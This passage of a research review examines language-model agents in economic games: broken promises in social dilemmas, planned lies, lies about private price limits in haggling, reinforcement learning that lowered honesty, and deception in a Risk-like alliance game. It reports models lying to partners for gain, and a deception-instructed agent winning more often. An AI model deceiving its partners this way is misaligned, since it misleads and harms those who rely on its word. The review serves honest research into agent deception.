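| El Farol bar | Go or stay at home | Staying is worth 0; going is worth 10 if fewer than half go, and −5 otherwise |

Each prompt gave the rules, told the model what it had publicly announced, and summarised the other players' announcements. The model then chose its action. The researchers had assigned all the announcements and no other players took part, so the results don't measure how listeners respond. This design let the researchers test each model on every distinct combination of announcements in groups of three, four and five. They ran each combination five times and kept the model's most common answer.

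On average the models broke 56.6% of their promises, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues sorted the broken promises by who would have gained or lost if everyone else had kept their word:

| Kind of broken promise | Agent's payoff | Group's welfare | Frequency when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Does not fall | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
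| Altruistic | Does not rise | Rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | Does not rise | 19.3% |

The overall rate of broken promises depends heavily on which promises the researchers assigned. In the public goods game, a player always earns most by contributing nothing. A model that did so every time would break five of the six possible promises, or 83%. In the diner's dilemma, a model that always ordered the expensive dish would break half. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke promises at exactly these rates, as they would if they ignored their own announcements.

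Some of the broken promises were also harmless. GPT-5 broke 83% of its promises in the weakest link game too, and every one of those breaches was win-win. For example, if an agent has announced an effort of 2 and the others have all announced 4, it helps everyone by raising its effort to 4.

Shi and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 score the models' stated reasoning for signs that they knew they were breaking a promise. Most of the 20,428 cases showed little or no awareness, and the researchers conclude that unreflective pursuit of payoffs is a bigger problem than deliberate deception. That fits the 83% and 50% rates. But the researchers asked each model only for brief reasoning about a promise it had not chosen, so this lack of expressed awareness is weak evidence of what the model would do with a promise of its own.

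### Planned lies and changes of mind

In *When Agents Lie*, agents chose their own announcements and had real partners. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick. Each round had four steps:

1. Each agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it planned to announce.
2. The agents made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones.
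3. Each agent saw all the announcements and privately chose its act.
4. After seeing everyone's acts and payoffs, each agent rated how far it trusted each of the others, from 1 to 5. These ratings went into its next planning prompt.

When an agent announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, the lie was planned if the agent had already planned to order the expensive dish, whereas an agent that had planned to order the cheap dish had changed its plan. The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke when all five used the same model, and the share of those breaks that they had planned.

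| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% / 100% | 27% / 98% | 98% / 100% |
| Public goods | 26% / 92% | 20% / 92% | 88% / 95% |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74% / 54% | 54% / 89% | 10% / 28% |
| Weakest link | 15% / 76% | 0% / – | 25% / 75% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% / 4% | 62% / 44% | 66% / 87% |
| El Farol bar | 49% / 32% | 37% / 74% | 99% / 100% |

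No model was consistently honest or consistently dishonest. In 13 of the 17 cases that included lies, most of the lies were planned. GPT's reversals in the volunteer's dilemma make sense, because a player who has promised to volunteer does better by not volunteering once someone else has promised too.

The planning prompt had separate questions about the intended act and the intended announcement, which may have suggested that the two could differ. *When Agents Lie* acknowledges that a written plan may not reflect how the model arrives at its choice.

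### More honesty, but little more cooperation

Over ten rounds, lying fell sharply in some groups and persisted in others. The table compares the first round with the last.

| Group | Announcements broken | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, diner's dilemma | 100% → 21% | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| GPT, diner's dilemma | 90% → 92% | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| GPT, public goods | 97% → 5% | 5.12 → 5.03 |
| Claude, public goods | 100% → 8% | 5.00 → 6.07 |
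| Llama, public goods | 89% → 90% | 5.99 → 5.21 |
| GPT, volunteer's dilemma | 10% → 33% | −0.12 → −1.53 |

Judging by the payoffs, agents often became more honest without changing anything else. In the diner's dilemma, everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each diner gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish. Claude agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time from start to finish, and became more honest mostly because they stopped promising to order the cheap one.

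The same thing happened when Claude and GPT agents shared a table. About 90% of their announcements were false in the first round and almost none by the fourth, and their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0. They still earned 2.00 each throughout. When every agent always announces the expensive dish and orders it, the announcements are true and agents keep making them, but they carry no information and nobody gains from them. This is called pooling, and someone looking only at the high trust ratings could easily miss it.

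Claude's public goods groups are the main exception. A payoff of 5.00 means nobody contributes, and 6.07 means agents contribute about 2.1 of their five tokens on average. Contributions, honesty and trust all rose together, which is consistent with repetition making promises credible. But *When Agents Lie* had no groups that played without announcements, so repetition might have raised contributions even without them. In Llama's groups, lying stayed at about 90% over the same ten rounds while contributions fell.

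### Did Llama believe what it heard?

A lone Llama agent did badly in the diner's dilemma when the other agents were all of another type. When it announced first, it averaged 0.82 among four GPT agents, who averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents it averaged 0.02, and they averaged 2.62. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

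*When Agents Lie* attributes this to Llama treating announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude ordered the expensive dish whatever they heard. If that is right, the Llama agent failed to learn from up to nine rounds of false promises, which a listener should in theory eventually ignore.

The payoffs allow a rough check. If the other four always ordered the expensive dish, the lone Llama agent must have ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds among GPT agents and 52% among Claude agents. In all-Llama groups, by contrast, agents ordered the cheap dish almost every time, although they nearly always announced the expensive one. So belief in other agents' announcements can't be the whole explanation, because Llama agents cooperated most readily when everyone was announcing the opposite. (The older Llama 3.3 had a similar habit in the experiments of Shi and colleagues, often ordering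 the cheap dish after an assigned promise to order the expensive one.)

Llama may have tended to order the cheap dish, which its partners then exploited. To tell this apart from credulity, researchers could change the other agents' announcements and keep the rest of the round the same, as Lowe and colleagues did with neural networks. The result also depends on the mix of agents. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents finished 2.85 ahead, which does not fit the view that Llama is easily exploited.

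The design may also have made it harder for agents to use what they had learned. The published prompts include the trust ratings when an agent makes its plan but not when it makes its final choice. For that choice, the agent sees the new promises and its own plan, but no reminder of who lied last time.

### Haggling with private price limits

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied lies about private information, not promises. A buyer and a seller negotiate over something cheap, such as rice or soap. The buyer will pay at most v_B, and the seller will accept no less than v_S, which is lower than v_B. In each of up to six rounds, both name a price and send a message at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices, p. The buyer gains v_B − p and the seller gains p − v_S. Without a deal,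 both get nothing.

The two gains add up to v_B − v_S, the *surplus*. The researchers used the *Nash bargaining solution* as a benchmark. This is the price that maximises the product of the two gains, and here it divides the surplus equally. They varied whether each agent knew the other's limit or only the range it came from. Five models each played against copies of themselves in 320 negotiations. In every condition, at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus.

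| Model | Both know | Only seller knows | Only buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

Knowing the other side's limit was a disadvantage for every model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues contrast this with theory, in which the informed side can take most of the surplus. One way to do so is with a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but this requires commitment, and these rules gave agents no way to bind themselves to a final price.

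The researchers suggest that informed agents gave way to an extreme opening offer from the uninformed side. A simple example shows how this could work. For the rice, the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00. Suppose the true limits are $1.65 and $2.55. An informed agent knows that its partner should refuse anything beyond that partner's limit, so it might open exactly there. An uninformed agent might open at the far end of the range. If both then concede at the same speed, the results are:

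| Who knows the other's limit | Buyer opens at | Seller opens at | Final price | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $1.65 | $2.55 | $2.10 | 50% |
| Only the seller | $1.20 | $2.55 | $1.875 | 75% |
| Only the buyer | $1.65 | $3.00 | $2.325 | 25% |
| Neither | $1.20 | $3.00 | $2.10 | 50% |

This matches the pattern for most of the models without any reference to what the agents said.

### Lies that did not pay

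GPT-5.2 could see both sides' true limits and rated the messages for honesty and credulity, each from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 0 means lying outright about one's limit, 1 means misleading without technically lying, 2 means withholding information, and 4 means being fully helpful even against one's own interest. A credulity score of 0 means ignoring or questioning everything, 2 means evaluating claims critically, and 4 means trusting completely.

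When only one side was informed, that side's honesty scores averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for all five models, and the other side's credulity scores averaged between 2.2 and 2.7. When neither side knew the other's limit, most agents were more sceptical, with credulity scores between 1.4 and 2.1. In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, an Opus seller with a limit of $1.32 said it could not go below $2.30, and sold at that price.

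Such lies apparently helped little overall, because the misleading side usually got the worse deal. The credulous side did better in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' results, although at one point they attribute the uneven prices to deceptive agents exploiting credulous ones. The judge would probably rate an agent as trusting if it responded politely to a claim, even if it refused to raise its offer. Since the agents could send messages in every condition, the experiment cannot show how much the messages affected the price.

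### Training agents to make money

These models had fixed weights and did not remember earlier negotiations, so they could not learn from being misled. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. Theirs is the only one of the four studies that trained agents under a conflict of interest.

In two versions of the experiment, only the buyer or only the seller learned, and the other agent remained the original model. The learner knew its partner's limit, while the partner did not know the learner's. Training worked as follows:

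1. At each step, the program drew 64 bargaining situations and had the agents negotiate each one 16 times, for up to four rounds.
2. The learner's reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. Trading at a loss gave a negative reward.
3. The program ranked the 16 rewards for each situation, subtracted the average rank of 8.5 and divided by the standard deviation. With no ties, the best negotiation scored about 1.63, however extreme its price.
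4. The learner's weights changed so that text from negotiations with positive scores became more likely and text from those with negative scores less likely. A small penalty discouraged it from moving far from the original model.

The researchers' training budget did not allow the model to reason in writing before answering. They used two update rules, GRPO and CISPO. GRPO limits how much the probability of each piece of text can usefully change in one update. CISPO lets every piece contribute but caps how heavily each one counts. Each run took up to 24 hours on eight graphics processors, and the researchers kept the version that earned the most in separate validation games.

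They then replayed about 320 negotiations per condition with the trained and original models, using the same limits for both. The table shows the changes in the condition used for training. Prices and payoffs are fractions of the surplus, and price changes include only completed deals.

| Measure | Buyer, GRPO | Buyer, CISPO | Seller, GRPO | Seller, CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −0.45 | −0.46 | +0.35 | +0.47 |
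| Learner's payoff | +0.34 | +0.37 | +0.31 | +0.18 |
| Learner's honesty score | −0.35 | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.72 |
| Partner's credulity score | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.46 | +0.02 |

Every learner trained for profit earned more and scored lower on honesty, though the reward had no term for deception. Ranking the rewards strengthened the effect. Without ranking, the buyer's honesty score still fell by 0.30 with GRPO, but only by 0.18 with CISPO.

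The fall in honesty is hard to interpret because the judge saw the prices as well as the words. In one pair of negotiations over salt, the original seller offered "a fair price" and asked for $5.50. A trained seller spoke of "a fair price that benefits both parties" and asked for $7.00, which was above the buyer's limit of $6.17. The judge scored the first seller 2 for honesty and the second 0. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that the wording stayed bland while the offers became extreme. Training may therefore have taught the agents to demand more while repeating pleasantries that had become false, rather than to invent lies.

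The same goes for the harm to partners. The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, and the buyer's average payoff fell from 0.63 of the surplus to −0.03. But a buyer knows its own limit, so no lie about the seller's costs could make a deal above that limit worthwhile. The original model was also a poor negotiator. In the salt example, the untrained buyer opened by offering the most it could afford.

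### When both sides learn

The third version, in which one model learned to play both roles against itself, is the stronger test because a partner with fixed weights cannot learn to discount false messages. The program chose the role and each side's information at random. Under the usual theory, buyers should have learned to ignore sales talk as it became less honest.

The judge's scores show no sign of this. When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers' honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO, but buyers' credulity rose by about 0.15 in both cases. Prices moved in the sellers' favour in most conditions. With CISPO, when only the buyer knew the other's limit, sellers gained 0.15 of the surplus and buyers lost 0.22, partly because the agents closed fewer deals. The two sides' combined payoff fell from 0.90 to 0.83.

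Even so, the model trained against itself did learn something as a buyer. It got a lower price from an untrained seller in nearly every condition, by up to 0.12 of the surplus. As a seller, it raised the price by more, between 0.09 and 0.27. The judge rated how the buyer reacted to claims, so a higher credulity score may also mean only that the buyer argued less.

The results also don't show that buyers would have stayed credulous with more training. The two roles shared the same trained weights, so a change that helped the seller could hurt the buyer, which would not happen between separate agents. The researchers also chose which version to keep by its reward, without checking whether its behaviour had settled. The final policy is evidence of what training on profit can do in a short time, but we can't tell whether it is an equilibrium.

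### Alliances in a conquest game

Agents with a record of past dealings can take a partner's earlier lies into account. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, gave agents such a record in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and the first to control two secretly assigned regions wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player can start a private conversation of up to eight messages to arrange a truce, share information or ask for troops, but no rule enforces these agreements.

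Forty people played 82 games against six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families. The researchers compared how the people played with how Gemini 3.1 Pro and agents drawn from all six models played from the same starting positions.

| Player | Games won | Negotiations ending in a deal | Agreements kept | Negotiations with deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.5% | 73.5% | 65.4% | Not measured |
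| All six models | 22.0% | 94.0% | 70.2% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 96.0% | 77.7% | 31.2% |

O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable than the agents, but only the difference between people and Gemini is clear. The difference between people and the mixed group could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Gemini also deceived its partners more often than the average agent but kept more of its agreements, so the two measures capture different things. For example, an agent can keep a truce while hiding that it wants the same territory.

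Agents benefited from being able to talk, although nothing bound them to what they said. Over 162 starting positions, they won 22.2% of games normally and 12.3% when they could not negotiate. The researchers then changed the instructions given to one agent in each game:

| Extra instruction | Games won | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
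| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% | 93.9% |
| Use deception when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% | 93.8% |
| Propose deals that favour you | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% | 95.1% |
| Ask for troops | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% | 90.0% |
| Keep to one partner | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% | 89.9% |

The deceptive agent won more often, and its opponents went on making deals with it just as readily. Accepting a deal commits an agent to nothing when neither side has to keep it, so this adds less evidence of credulity than it seems to. Opponents keeping their own promises to a known liar would be stronger evidence, but the figures for kept agreements cover only the agent with the extra instruction. Asking for troops helped almost as much as deception, with hardly any more lying.

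Players also had little chance to develop reputations. The games averaged about eight rounds, and players saw only the attacks they took part in. A victim could warn others in private, but the others could not independently check the story. In a longer or more public game, the deceptive agent might have run out of willing partners.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that repeated dealings made the agent with one partner more reliable. This is plausible, but its instructions also required it to return to that partner every turn "regardless of circumstances", which is close to an instruction to be loyal. A fairer test would vary how often the same agents meet while keeping their instructions the same.

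None of the four studies tested enforcement. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that future versions could forbid players to break agreements, or take troops from those who do. Testing this with the same models and private conversations would show how much binding agreements add to talk, a question that earlier experiments with contracts between neural networks left open. All four studies took place in simulated games, so agents that trade with real money on behalf of different owners could behave differently, especially if a cheated owner can complain, sue or switch to another supplier.
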